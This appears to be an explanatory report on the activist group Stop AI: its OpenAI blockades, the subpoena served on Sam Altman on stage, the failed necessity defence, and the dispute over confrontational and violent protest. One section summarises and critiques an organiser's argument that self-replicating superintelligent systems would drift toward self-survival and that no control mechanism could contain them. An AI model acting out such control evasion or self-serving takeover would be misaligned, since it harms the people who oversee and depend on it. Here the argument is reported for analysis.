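# The subpoena served on Sam Altman on stage in 2025 and the dispute over confrontational protest against AI companies

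## Stop AI, the OpenAI blockades and the necessity defence (2024 to October 2025)

Stop AI is a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants governments to permanently ban the development of superintelligence, AI that would surpass humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The group thinks building it would probably cause human extinction. In 2024 and 2025 its members repeatedly blocked the street and the doors outside OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and prosecutors charged three of them with misdemeanours.

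The case became national news on 3 November 2025, when an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office walked onto a theatre stage with a subpoena (a legal order to testify or produce evidence) for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Defence lawyers wanted Altman as a witness for the necessity defence, an unusual argument that the blockades broke the law but were justified because the protesters were trying to prevent a greater harm. It did not prevent a jury from convicting Wynd Kaufmyn, the first of the three to stand trial, in 2026. People who worry about AI still disagree about whether such confrontation helps their cause.

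### The group and what it wants

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024. Both came from PauseAI, a larger group that campaigns lawfully for a halt to the most advanced AI development. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), they split from PauseAI because they wanted to practise civil disobedience (open, nonviolent lawbreaking for a political or moral end) and PauseAI did not. A Stop AI press release (2025) also lists Derek Allen as a third co-founder.

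Kirchner was a former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student who had moved from Seattle. Reichstadter, the experienced protester among them, had chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington, D.C., in 2022 over the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign in Oakland. Kaufmyn had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. The public broadcaster KQED described the group as mostly a handful of people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. The group's biggest advertised protest at OpenAI, in February 2025, drew 75 people, according to its own event page.

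Stop AI is a small group with far-reaching demands. In its written proposal, it asks governments to destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and to disband the companies that exist to build them. It also wants a federal agency whose staff "must believe" that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. The proposal would first outlaw any neural network trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and later lower the cap to 10¹².

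That second number looks like a mistake. The proposal compares it to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Watson's 80 teraFLOPS is a speed (operations per second), while the cap applies to the total operations used in training. Watson would have reached the cap in about an eightieth of a second. Taken literally, the rule would ban nearly every neural network in use, although the same document answers "Not necessarily" to the question of whether Stop AI wants to ban all AI.

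Stop AI's members give the same reasons for fearing human extinction in almost everything they publish. They argue that nobody should build something smarter than humans, because nobody can show by experiment, in advance, that it will stay safe forever, and because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. "They don't have proof that it will stay safe forever," Kirchner told KQED outside OpenAI in February 2025. The group also appeals to authority, citing a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which it summarises as a 19% chance of extinction, the warnings of the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and Altman's remark that the worst case is "lights out for all of us".

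One organiser went much further in an October 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* puts the long-run risk above 99%. The argument is roughly that a superintelligence would consist of many pieces of hardware and code, and that making and maintaining them would require conditions that kill people, such as extreme temperatures. The pieces would vary as they copied and replaced each other, and the variants that best secured their own survival would spread. Over time the whole system would drift towards reshaping the environment to suit itself, whatever goal its designers gave it, and no control mechanism could catch every way this might happen.

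The two arguments support different conclusions. The lack of a safety proof is a decent reason for caution, but not for picking 99% over 5%. The high number rests entirely on the drift argument, particularly its claim that control must fail eventually. A commenter on the post objected that only a fringe, even among people worried about AI, believes the figure. The organiser broadly accepted the commenter's criticism of the press release that carried it, and also rejected the idea, popular with colleagues, that human-level AI could arrive within the year. A claim that control will fail eventually is hard to use in a necessity defence, which generally requires the harm to be imminent.

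### The blockades

According to the proposal, a small group could "very easily" stop development by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. The organiser was more modest, saying that a few people at the gate could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw public attention, but that other communities would have to do the rest. Both texts rule out violence.

The first action came on 12 September 2024, when members blocked the road in front of OpenAI's building at 1515 Third Street. On 24 September and again on 21 October they blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street. Stop AI listed the three dates when it announced that Kirchner and Reichstadter would go on trial on 6 January 2025, though it already expected a postponement. By October the members also planned to sit down at the gate, accept arrest, and return each time they were released until a judge kept them in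 custody, and then to plead necessity in court.

The protest that led to Kaufmyn's conviction was on Saturday, 22 February 2025. Stop AI had advertised it as "a legal protest", partly to demand an FBI investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The medical examiner had ruled the death a suicide. But Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported that the group had also said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors. Kirchner announced an "act of civil disobedience" through a bullhorn, and Reichstadter put a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it, claiming a "right of necessity".

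According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business after Chaining Doors*, OpenAI called 911 and asked for the protesters' removal. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain. KQED, which had a reporter there, reported that OpenAI's offices were closed that day, a detail missing from the prosecutors' summary.

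The two accounts are compatible. The pavement offer makes the protesters look stubborn, and the closed office makes the offence look small, since the chain can't have kept many people from working. But the closure also weakens the defence, because if nobody was working in the building, it is hard to see what dangerous work the chain interrupted.

Kaufmyn faced four misdemeanour counts under the California Penal Code:

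- interfering with a business (section 602.1(a))
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business (602(k))
- unlawful assembly (407)
- refusing to disperse at a riot (409)

The District Attorney's account describes no violence, although the last of these includes the word "riot". Kirchner and Reichstadter also faced trespass and other charges over the protests since 2024. Kaufmyn risked up to a year in jail, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

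In 2025, while the case awaited trial, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Unlike the blockades, the strike did not obstruct anyone. He demanded that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him, acknowledge AI's risk to human existence and call for an end to AI development. Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he said, his body was starting to shut down.

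### What the necessity defence requires

California judges explain the defence to juries with a standard text, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). It works differently from an ordinary denial. The defendant in effect concedes the crime, and the law declines to punish it as a matter of public policy. That suited people who, as KQED put it, readily admitted blocking OpenAI's business. The price is that the burden of proof moves to the defendant, who must show that each of six things is more likely than not:

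1. The defendant acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to someone.
2. There was no adequate legal alternative.
3. The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. The defendant actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed so too.
6. The defendant had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

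Stop AI can easily meet some of the defence's requirements. Its members did not create the danger they feared. Their sincerity is hard to doubt, since Kaufmyn said that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years", and Reichstadter had gone without food for a month. Proportionality is not much of a problem either, because the danger of a chained door trapping somebody in a fire is small compared with the death of everyone.

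The first difficulty for the defence is showing that there was an emergency. Extinction is certainly a significant evil, but it must also be imminent. A 2014 appeal decision, excerpted in Alexi's *What is the test for the defense of necessity?*, requires a "significant and imminent evil", and the notes to the jury instruction refer to harm in the immediate future. A harm one to three years away is hard to call imminent. The organiser's 99% argument is weaker still, because it depends on failures building up over an unspecified and possibly very long time. The organiser seems to have noticed this problem, since the October 2024 post rests the defence on harms it says OpenAI was already causing, such as disinformation and deepfakes. Those are easier to call imminent, but much harder to call an emergency that justifies chaining a door. The instruction also doesn't say how probable a harm must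 be, so it leaves open whether a 19% chance of extinction, which might well count as an emergency in ordinary speech, is one in law.

The lack of a legal alternative is even harder to prove. The police had offered the protesters one a few feet away, on the pavement, and they could also have turned to lawsuits, lobbying and elections. The defence's best reply is that these alternatives were not adequate, because lawful campaigning had not stopped the companies and might not have time to work if disaster was a year or two off. But that argument depends on the short timeline, since every extra year before the danger arrives is another year for legal means to work. Stop AI treats its favourite poll, in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence, as proof that the government ignores the public, but a prosecutor could use it to argue that ordinary politics had a good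 chance of succeeding.

The defence also requires that a reasonable person would have shared the fear and thought the act necessary. Expert warnings make the fear fairly easy to defend. Whether a reasonable person would think that locking an empty office on a Saturday afternoon was necessary to prevent extinction is much less clear, and the group concedes in its own proposal that peaceful civil disobedience "may not work". The notes to the instruction describe a case in which a court held that a homeless man charged with sleeping in a park was entitled to the defence, because he needed sleep and could not afford to get it legally. Sleeping in the park met his need directly that same night, whereas a blockade could prevent extinction only through a long chain of other people's decisions.

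### Why a judge can keep it from the jury

A defendant has no automatic right to put the necessity defence to a jury. The judge must instruct the jury on it only if there is "substantial evidence" for it, meaning evidence that, if believed, would let a reasonable jury find the defence more likely than not. The judge can refuse the instruction if any one element lacks adequate evidence. In *People v. Miceli*, as summarised by Lexplug, a California appeal court upheld a refusal because the defendant had an adequate legal alternative and had not shown that complaining to the police would be futile. In Stop AI's case, a judge could refuse the instruction on the ground that the protesters could have demonstrated legally on the pavement, without deciding whether AI threatens human extinction.

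One limit in the notes is aimed at protesters and denies the necessity defence to people who interfere with someone else's constitutional right, as demonstrators at an abortion clinic do. This may not cover a blockade of a technology company, so the ordinary elements of the defence were probably the bigger obstacle.

This mattered a great deal to the defendants, who told KQED that they were taking the charges to court to raise awareness. Stop AI said that a jury of ordinary people would be asked about extinction from AI for the first time in history. Without the necessity defence, the jury would mostly hear about a chain and a refusal to move. Kaufmyn guessed that the trial would last about ten days with the defence and less without it.

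More ambitiously, the organiser wrote that if they won, members might be able to block AI offices and data centres "to our heart's content", or at least keep blocking OpenAI's. An acquittal would not have allowed this. A trial court's verdict binds no other court, and since prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal, no higher court would have ruled on the necessity defence. Police could still have cleared the doors, and OpenAI could have sued for damages. Juries also do not give reasons, so an acquittal would not have shown for certain that the jurors considered superintelligence an emergency.

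An acquittal might still have influenced later cases informally. Defence lawyers could have pointed to the judge's decision to allow the defence, and prosecutors might have been slower to bring further charges. A conviction offered a better route to a binding precedent because a convicted defendant can appeal, but California's appeal courts are slow, and their opinion would have set a precedent only if they published it.

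As OpenAI's chief executive, Altman could have helped to show that fear of the technology was reasonable, and having him say so under oath would have given the defendants the public hearing they wanted. His testimony probably could not have shown that they had no legal alternative, which the necessity defence also requires.

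## The subpoena on stage, the reactions and the outcome in court (November 2025 to August 2026)

The San Francisco Public Defender's Office, acting for the defence, had been trying for some time to serve Altman with a subpoena before the case reached a jury. On Monday 3 November 2025, he was due to give a publicly listed talk at the Sydney Goldstein Theater with Steve Kerr, head coach of the Golden State Warriors basketball team.

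### At the theatre

Manny Yekutiel, who runs the San Francisco restaurant and event space Manny's, hosted the conversation. *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr* (Simon and Council, 2025), by two reporters who were in the audience, is the fullest account. Kerr and Altman had just joined Yekutiel on stage when a man left his second-row seat, in a front corner with direct access to the stage, and jumped onto the stage holding out a piece of paper. He mentioned the public defender's office and said he had a subpoena for Altman.

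Yekutiel, who was sitting nearest, blocked the man. Altman stayed in his chair while Yekutiel took the paper and passed it over Altman's shoulder to a security official, who walked away with it. Guards led the man out while the nearly full house booed him. "Wow, getting off to a dramatic start already," Yekutiel joked, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Gets Served Subpoena Live Onstage*. Yekutiel said afterward that he suspected a stunt but had not seen what was on the paper.

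Some early coverage misidentified the man. Gazetteer SF's *A table divided*, a commentary by someone who was there, described him as apparently affiliated with Stop AI. He was an investigator for the Public Defender's Office, the city agency that represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. The office confirmed this the next day, a Tuesday, which may be why Landymore wrongly dates the talk to Tuesday. The mistake about the man matters more than the date, because it presents a defence investigator delivering court papers as an activist storming a stage.

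Later in the talk, Altman told the audience that AI was unusual in that it "could go really wrong", and people laughed. He then said he hoped there would be far more good AI to counteract the bad. The defence would have wanted the first remark under oath. The second shows why calling him as a witness was risky, since a prosecutor could have asked him to explain at length why the danger was a reason for responsible companies to keep building.

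### Whether the service counted

Altman never touched the document, but that doesn't necessarily matter in California. Simon and Council reported that the courts' guidance there treats people as served even if they refuse to take the papers.

The investigator needed to find Altman in person because section 1328 of the California Penal Code generally requires a criminal subpoena to be delivered to the witness personally. Section 1328d allows delivery by post or messenger, but the subpoena then takes effect only when the witness acknowledges receipt. A subpoena left at OpenAI's front desk would probably not have obliged Altman to do anything.

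Yekutiel took the paper on stage before Altman could accept or decline it, so a lawyer could argue that nobody delivered it to Altman. I doubt that argument would succeed, because the investigator had announced the subpoena a few feet away from him.

The Public Defender's Office said its investigator had "lawfully served" Altman, and press reports of the later court fight do not mention a dispute over the service.

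A valid subpoena obliges a witness to appear unless a judge cancels it. Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* said that Altman was required to testify. That was a fair reading in November 2025, but it stayed accurate for only a few weeks.

### Process or publicity

A commenter in *Sam Altman Subpoenaed on Stage* (2025), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, wrote, "Serving a subpoena in this manner is for publicity, not process." The commenter thought that the defence wanted company records, which any reasonably senior employee could have been subpoenaed for, and that certified mail would have been enough. Both points look wrong. The Public Defender's Office called Altman "a potential witness", and no colleague could testify in his place about what he believed. A letter would have worked only if he had chosen to acknowledge it.

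The office also said its investigators had already tried to serve the subpoena several times, at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal. Another commenter quoted this in reply and added that a publicly paid investigator had no obvious reason to want publicity.

The earlier attempts to serve Altman are a good reason for going to a public event, but a weaker one for going on stage. The office did not say that it had tried his home or his lawyers, or that anyone had waited for him at the theatre door. Perhaps the investigator thought the stage was the only place where security could not keep them apart. But his clients' side plainly wanted attention, and he had a seat from which he could reach the stage in seconds. Most likely, the defence really did need to serve Altman, and nobody on its side minded doing it in front of an audience.

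One commenter in the thread objected instead to a man with a full backpack rushing at a speaker, and warned that such scenes would lead security guards to react violently in future. That complaint holds up even if the service was lawful, because nobody in the theatre could have known that the man was carrying only court papers.

It is less clear whose subpoena it was. Stop AI referred to "our public defender", as if one lawyer represented the whole group, and the Public Defender's Office named no client. Kaufmyn later said that her own attorney had subpoenaed Altman, but at her trial she named her attorney as Rose Mishaan, whom press reports do not connect with the Public Defender's Office. Kaufmyn may have changed lawyers in between, or she may have been speaking loosely about a joint defence. No other defendant has publicly claimed the subpoena.

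### What Stop AI and the press made of it

Stop AI took credit in an overnight post on X, in which it accused OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth" and said the blockades were meant to slow the company down. Reichstadter told KQED that Altman was to testify "that he is consciously endangering the existence of humanity". A competent lawyer would not expect that admission, but could more realistically aim to have Altman confirm his past warnings.

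Kirchner was more modest about the blockades in The Daily Beast's *Billionaire AI Overlord Ambushed Onstage*, saying he hoped they would "get some traction on this idea" that nobody should build something more intelligent than humans. This is a more believable description of protest than the claim to have slowed OpenAI down. It is also worse for the necessity defence, which is hard to apply to people who break the law to spread an idea.

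The press mostly treated the event as entertainment. Many reports relied on the same two statements, one from the Public Defender's Office and one from Stop AI, so the extinction argument reached a large audience, but only as a sentence or two in a story about an embarrassed billionaire. Landymore added that Altman himself had warned of AI's dangers. Others missed the protesters' message. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, was not sure the subpoena was real and wondered whether it was a preview of Altman's deposition in the copyright cases. A Hacker News commenter also thought first of angry copyright holders.

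OpenAI did not respond to KQED's questions about the case, and Altman's lawyer, Gabriel Bronshteyn, declined to comment.

### OpenAI's own subpoenas

OpenAI was facing criticism that autumn for subpoenas it had sent to its critics in connection with Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, collected statements from both sides. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time staff, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, but OpenAI also asked for all documents about SB 53, a California bill on transparency at large AI companies that Encode was promoting. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another nonprofit critic, received a similar demand in Oklahoma and said he had no part in the Musk case.

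Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas were routine in litigation and that the company wanted to know who was funding these groups. He described the request for "all" documents as standard language that lawyers then negotiate down. He also said deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that this one had called ahead.

Thezvi, a harsh critic of OpenAI's conduct here, found the SB 53 request indefensible, and it is hard to see what a state transparency bill had to do with Musk. In that respect OpenAI's subpoenas were more intrusive than Altman's, which asked one man to testify in a case about a protest at his own company's entrance, though Altman was served far more publicly. Kwon defended subpoenas in general as an ordinary way to gather facts that does not assign blame, and that defence applies equally to the one his chief executive received.

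### From the motion to quash to the trial

Altman's lawyers filed a motion to quash, asking a judge to cancel the subpoena. On 21 November, at the Bryant Street courthouse, Judge Maria E. Evangelista ruled that the trial judge should decide the motion. This made sense because the value of Altman's testimony depended on which defences the trial judge would allow.

The hearing ended with a postponement to 5 December, although the local radio station KALW titled its report *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025). The court then moved the date again, to 29 January 2026.

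Kaufmyn, the public source for the ruling, told Gazetteer SF when her trial began that a judge had quashed the subpoena in December. Neither she nor the press coverage gave the grounds. A reasonable guess is that the judge found Altman's testimony irrelevant. The defendants admitted the blockade, so he had little to add about it, and his views on extinction would matter only if the judge allowed the necessity defence. Kaufmyn said that she and her lawyers hoped to reissue the subpoena, and that calling Altman would be "more than appropriate" if they got the defence.

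Her trial, which was supposed to be Stop AI's great public hearing, finally started in 2026, but its opening drew much less coverage than the few seconds on stage when the subpoena was served. About 20 Stop AI members, most of them in red, held a press conference on the steps of City Hall an hour before she was due in court. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. Kaufmyn said that many people were probably watching the livestream, and blamed the short notice, since the court had ordered her to appear only the previous Thursday. That is a reasonable explanation for the low attendance that morning.

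### The verdict and the sentence

The San Francisco District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, announced on 9 June 2026 that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn on all four misdemeanour counts. The trial evidence her office described concerned only the protest of 22 February 2025, not the 2024 blockades. Jenkins said the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her wording is strong for people who sat in front of a chained door, and none of the four convictions was for hurting or threatening anyone.

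It is unclear whether the jurors considered the necessity defence. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* ("First in the world", 2026) suggests that they did, reporting that the jury was not persuaded that the fear of AI justified breaking the law. But that line comes from a summary above an article based partly on other outlets' reports, and a journalist could easily write it about any defendant who had offered such a justification and lost. Neither the District Attorney's announcement nor Local News Matters' short report of the verdict, *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026), mentions necessity. A guilty verdict is consistent with the jurors hearing the defence and rejecting it, or with the judge keeping it from them and leaving them little to decide.

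It is unclear whether a jury was "asked about the extinction threat", as Stop AI had promised. There is no report that the defence reissued the subpoena. Altman almost certainly did not testify, since his appearance in a criminal court would have been national news.

The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, though she had guessed about 30. News outlets reported that she would serve about a week. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) gave a seven-day term starting on Friday 14 August. ynet explained that California's rules for counting jail time would roughly halve the sentence, while Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) attributed the reduction to time already served.

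Kaufmyn appears to be the first person to serve a jail sentence after being convicted over a protest against AI. Several outlets called her the first person believed to have gone to jail for protesting against AI, but Reichstadter had been in the same county's jail eight months earlier. Police arrested him outside OpenAI on 4 December 2025 for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away, and the jail was holding him without bond the next day.

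Jail brought back some of the attention that the trial had lacked. Kaufmyn spoke by phone to Democracy Now! for *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* (2026) and warned that AI systems "may kill all of us". But most of her short statement was about harms she said AI was already causing, including surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and its use by the Israeli military in Gaza. Talking about these harms reaches listeners who find extinction far-fetched, but Stop AI had set out to present the risk of extinction to a jury as the emergency.

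The cases against the other two defendants have no reported outcome. Evangelista issued a warrant for Kirchner on 21 November 2025, when he failed to appear in court after breaking with the group. When Kaufmyn's trial began, nobody in Stop AI had seen Kirchner since he vanished. Reichstadter was out of jail by then and spoke beside Kaufmyn at City Hall. If his case reaches trial, his lawyers could still ask to use the necessity defence.

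## The dispute over blockades and public confrontation (2024 to 2026)

People who shared Stop AI's fear of superintelligence were arguing about its tactics a year before the subpoena. On 14 October 2024, a week before the sit-in planned for Florida Street, the organiser Remmelt Ellen posted *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users worry about AI risk. Users voted the post down to −13. The highest-rated reply, at +121, came from the user titotal, who thought the group's press release was so badly written that it would "hurt your cause".

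### The forum debate

titotal's complaint was mostly that readers who checked the 99% figure would write the group off as cranks. Another user, ClimateDoc, doubted that the public checks such things, and argued that Extinction Rebellion had succeeded in Britain with claims that went beyond climate science. That may be true of the general public, but users of the forum did check. Within hours Oscar Sykes had looked up the press release's claim that experts put the risk at 14–30%, and found that the survey behind the lower figure had a median of 5%. Ellen conceded the mistake.

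A user called MaxRa thought the barricade came too early because the public saw no immediate danger and would probably ridicule it. MaxRa suggested it might be better to wait until after some concrete harm. Ellen answered that OpenAI was already hurting people through job losses, deepfakes and its use of copyrighted work, but admitted that no major accident had happened yet. Those harms are reasons to protest, but they don't really answer MaxRa's point about timing.

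The post's score of −13 is a poor measure of what readers thought of blockades, because much of the criticism was about the writing. NickLaing agreed with everything titotal said but still voted for the post because he respected people with the conviction to stand up to OpenAI. He doubted that the barricade would do much to stop AI, but called it a good small step.

On LessWrong, a related forum, commenters in the thread *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* said more about the tactic itself. One wrote that this kind of protest "makes no one in the Valley want to associate with you". This objection is serious because a blockade most directly annoys AI company employees, who can refuse work, speak out or quit.

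Another commenter replied with the theory of Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. Hallam argues that people who say they support the cause but can't stand the methods already agree with the protesters on what matters, and that the protesters are looking for the few who might join them. In his account, the movement keeps growing if the authorities ignore it and gains sympathy if they overreact.

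Stop AI stayed small. *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a Techdirt article by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, cites a count of four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. About as many people came to City Hall when Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026.

The commenter who explained Hallam's theory disagreed with part of it, and thought that moderates get the results, but within limits that extremists set. This is one version of the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more radical groups raise or lower support for its moderate groups.

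### PauseAI's refusal to break the law

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, is the moderate group in this dispute. In 2024 its leaders said they were not considering sit-ins or encampments near AI offices, according to a WIRED report excerpted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, wanted it to be "the moderate base for a lot of organizations in this space". Meindertsma said that more disruptive action was not justified at the moment.

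PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* requires everyone at a protest to remain nonviolent and obey the law. PauseAI US goes further. Its public statement of November 2025 describes organisers turning away signs that show blood and assigning a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. The rules are partly meant to protect the group's image. PauseAI tells members that they "need to be extra careful to not look crazy" because people often dismiss their concerns as crazy.

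Elmore told Goldman of Stop AI's founders, "I kicked them out." Reichstadter told UnHerd (*Inside the AI resistance*, 2026) that he and Kirchner had bonded over the idea of civil resistance. PauseAI US and Stop AI were not always so separate. In February 2024, PauseAI US held a joint protest outside OpenAI with No AGI, the name Kirchner used before Stop AI existed.

Lawful protest has trouble attracting attention. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account, describes meetings with congressional staff that seemed to go fairly well and a protest that was good for solidarity but attracted little outside attention. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* credits ControlAI, a campaign group that holds no demonstrations, with getting British parliamentarians to sign a statement on extinction risk.

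Working with governments has also achieved more than blockades have. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Act among the successes of the insider approach. But President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, which is a fair argument for winning over voters as well as officials. In 2025, the AI researcher David Krueger launched the group Evitable to "inform and organize the public", which does not require blockades.

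### Urgency, consistency and cost

The simplest argument for confrontation is that there isn't much time. *Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, another forum post, cites the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone, along with a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. It proposes borrowing the climate movement's methods to get a pause.

One reply was that a blockade lets a few people decide for everybody else. Even if most people worried about AI think a blockade would do harm, perhaps by turning OpenAI's engineers against safety work, the minority who disagree can go ahead, and the whole movement suffers if they are wrong. A supporter of blockades could fairly answer that waiting for agreement means doing nothing, particularly if disaster is only a few years away. Still, a group of about 20 people should be at least a little worried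 when most of its natural allies think it is making a mistake.

Stop AI mostly treated those allies as opponents. Transformer reported that in February 2025 one of its protesters jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called Neil Buddy Shah, who chaired the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, a "fucking murderer". Two months later a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning about AI.

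Supporters also argue that confrontation is consistent with their beliefs about the danger of AI. Techdirt quotes Kirchner as saying on a podcast in October 2024 that a criminal record doesn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". If someone really expects their family to die within a few years, standing on the pavement with a sign seems too mild a response.

But the same argument would also justify violence, and critics use it to taunt people worried about AI, saying they would be bombing the companies if they meant it. *You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong essay from April 2026, argues that violence would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent, so believing in the danger is no reason to commit it. Likewise, fear of extinction is a strong reason to blockade a company only if the blockade would help prevent extinction, which it may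 or may not do.

Some supporters had a more practical theory. *OpenAI defected but we can take honest actions* describes OpenAI as weaker than it looked, since it expected to lose $5 billion in a year and depended on investors for cash. It argues that the company would fail if enough communities worked together to hold it liable for harm. Chaining one door for part of a Saturday could not create that much pressure. The communities never joined together in this way, and by April 2026 OpenAI was reporting annualised revenue of $25 billion, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*.

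The protesters also bear legal costs. A forum user called Jason, a former appeal court clerk, warned Ellen in 2024 that OpenAI could sue. Ellen had not considered this and could not say whether a lawsuit would be a serious personal risk or a great chance to present the case against OpenAI in public. Kirchner had no money to hand over, but that would not reassure a potential recruit who owned a house.

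Supporters can credit the blockades with the subpoena, since without them there would have been no criminal case in which a lawyer could call Altman as a witness. The argument is sound but limited, because Altman almost certainly never testified and the public saw only a brief scene on a stage.

Almost everything else in this dispute is about confrontation in general rather than the subpoena. People sometimes treat them as the same issue, as Techdirt does when it lists the subpoena with the blockades under the heading "Targeting OpenAI". Stop AI encouraged this by taking credit for the interruption. But the investigator worked for a city agency and was legally delivering a court document, so objections to lawbreaking don't apply to him, although the complaint that he frightened people by rushing at a speaker does.

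### Kirchner and the lockdown of 21 November 2025

Less than three weeks after the subpoena, Stop AI said in a public statement that Kirchner had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's funds. Goldman identifies the member as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders. Stop AI also said that Kirchner had renounced nonviolence, and that the alleged victim feared Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. The group expelled Kirchner, told the police and warned the companies. No court has ruled on the allegations.

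Kirchner was supposed to speak at a press conference outside the courthouse at 8 am on Friday 21 November, but he did not appear. He had posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. WIRED reported that shortly before 11 am, police received an emergency call about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices. The company told its San Francisco staff to stay inside, and to take off their badges and avoid clothes with its logo when they left.

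It is unclear how close this came to an attack. According to Goldman, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and a senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff that there was no sign of "active threat activity". Transformer reported that the other member had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons. Stop AI's statement did not claim this; it said that the member had refused to hand over money and feared what Kirchner might do next.

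PauseAI US condemned the threat and stressed that it had not worked with Stop AI since the group was founded. Stop AI had acted responsibly in reporting its own co-founder, but it ended its statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found the ending really inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had reason to fear for their safety.

John Sherman, the podcaster who had interviewed Kirchner in 2024, publicly begged him not to use violence, saying that it would "fail miserably". Sherman himself had once said that burning down AI labs was the proper reaction to the risk. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had hired him earlier in 2025 and quickly parted ways with him over that remark.

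Kirchner's case is the best evidence for the worry that confrontational groups attract or produce people who turn to violence. Elmore expelled him from a law-abiding group for wanting to break the law, he took up blockades, and then he allegedly gave up on nonviolence too. But he is one person, and Stop AI expelled him for breaking its central rule. Blockades may have been a step towards violence for him, or he may have been desperate enough to turn to it without them.

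### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Prosecutors charged him. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that officers found a manifesto naming other AI executives. Moreno-Gama had also written online about the existential risk from AI.

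Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, but he had been in contact with both. PauseAI told Goldman that he had joined its public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. One from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." On Stop AI's public forum he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group said it answered with a firm yes and that he then stopped posting, several months before the attack.

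This record does little to support the idea that lawbreaking groups draw in violent people, since the suspect spent far more time on the server of the group that forbids lawbreaking. Elmore pointed out that this server was separate from PauseAI US's organising channels, and said that the group vets its volunteers. Vetting volunteers can't do much to control who reads a public chat.

Valerie Sizemore, one of five co-leaders of Stop AI, thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because it would "give people something other than violence to do". That could be true of some frightened people, but if the allegations against Kirchner are right, organising clearly did not keep him from violence.

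### Who raised the temperature

Weiss-Blatt blames talk of imminent extinction more than the blockades. She argues that it can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence, and she told Goldman that the November lockdown had been a warning. Her strongest evidence is Reichstadter's statement in September 2024 that if people treated AI developers with precautions in proportion to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been nonviolent. Reichstadter's sentence still goes far beyond a neutral warning about risk, and a group that bans talk of violence on its forum should not have had a co-founder writing it.

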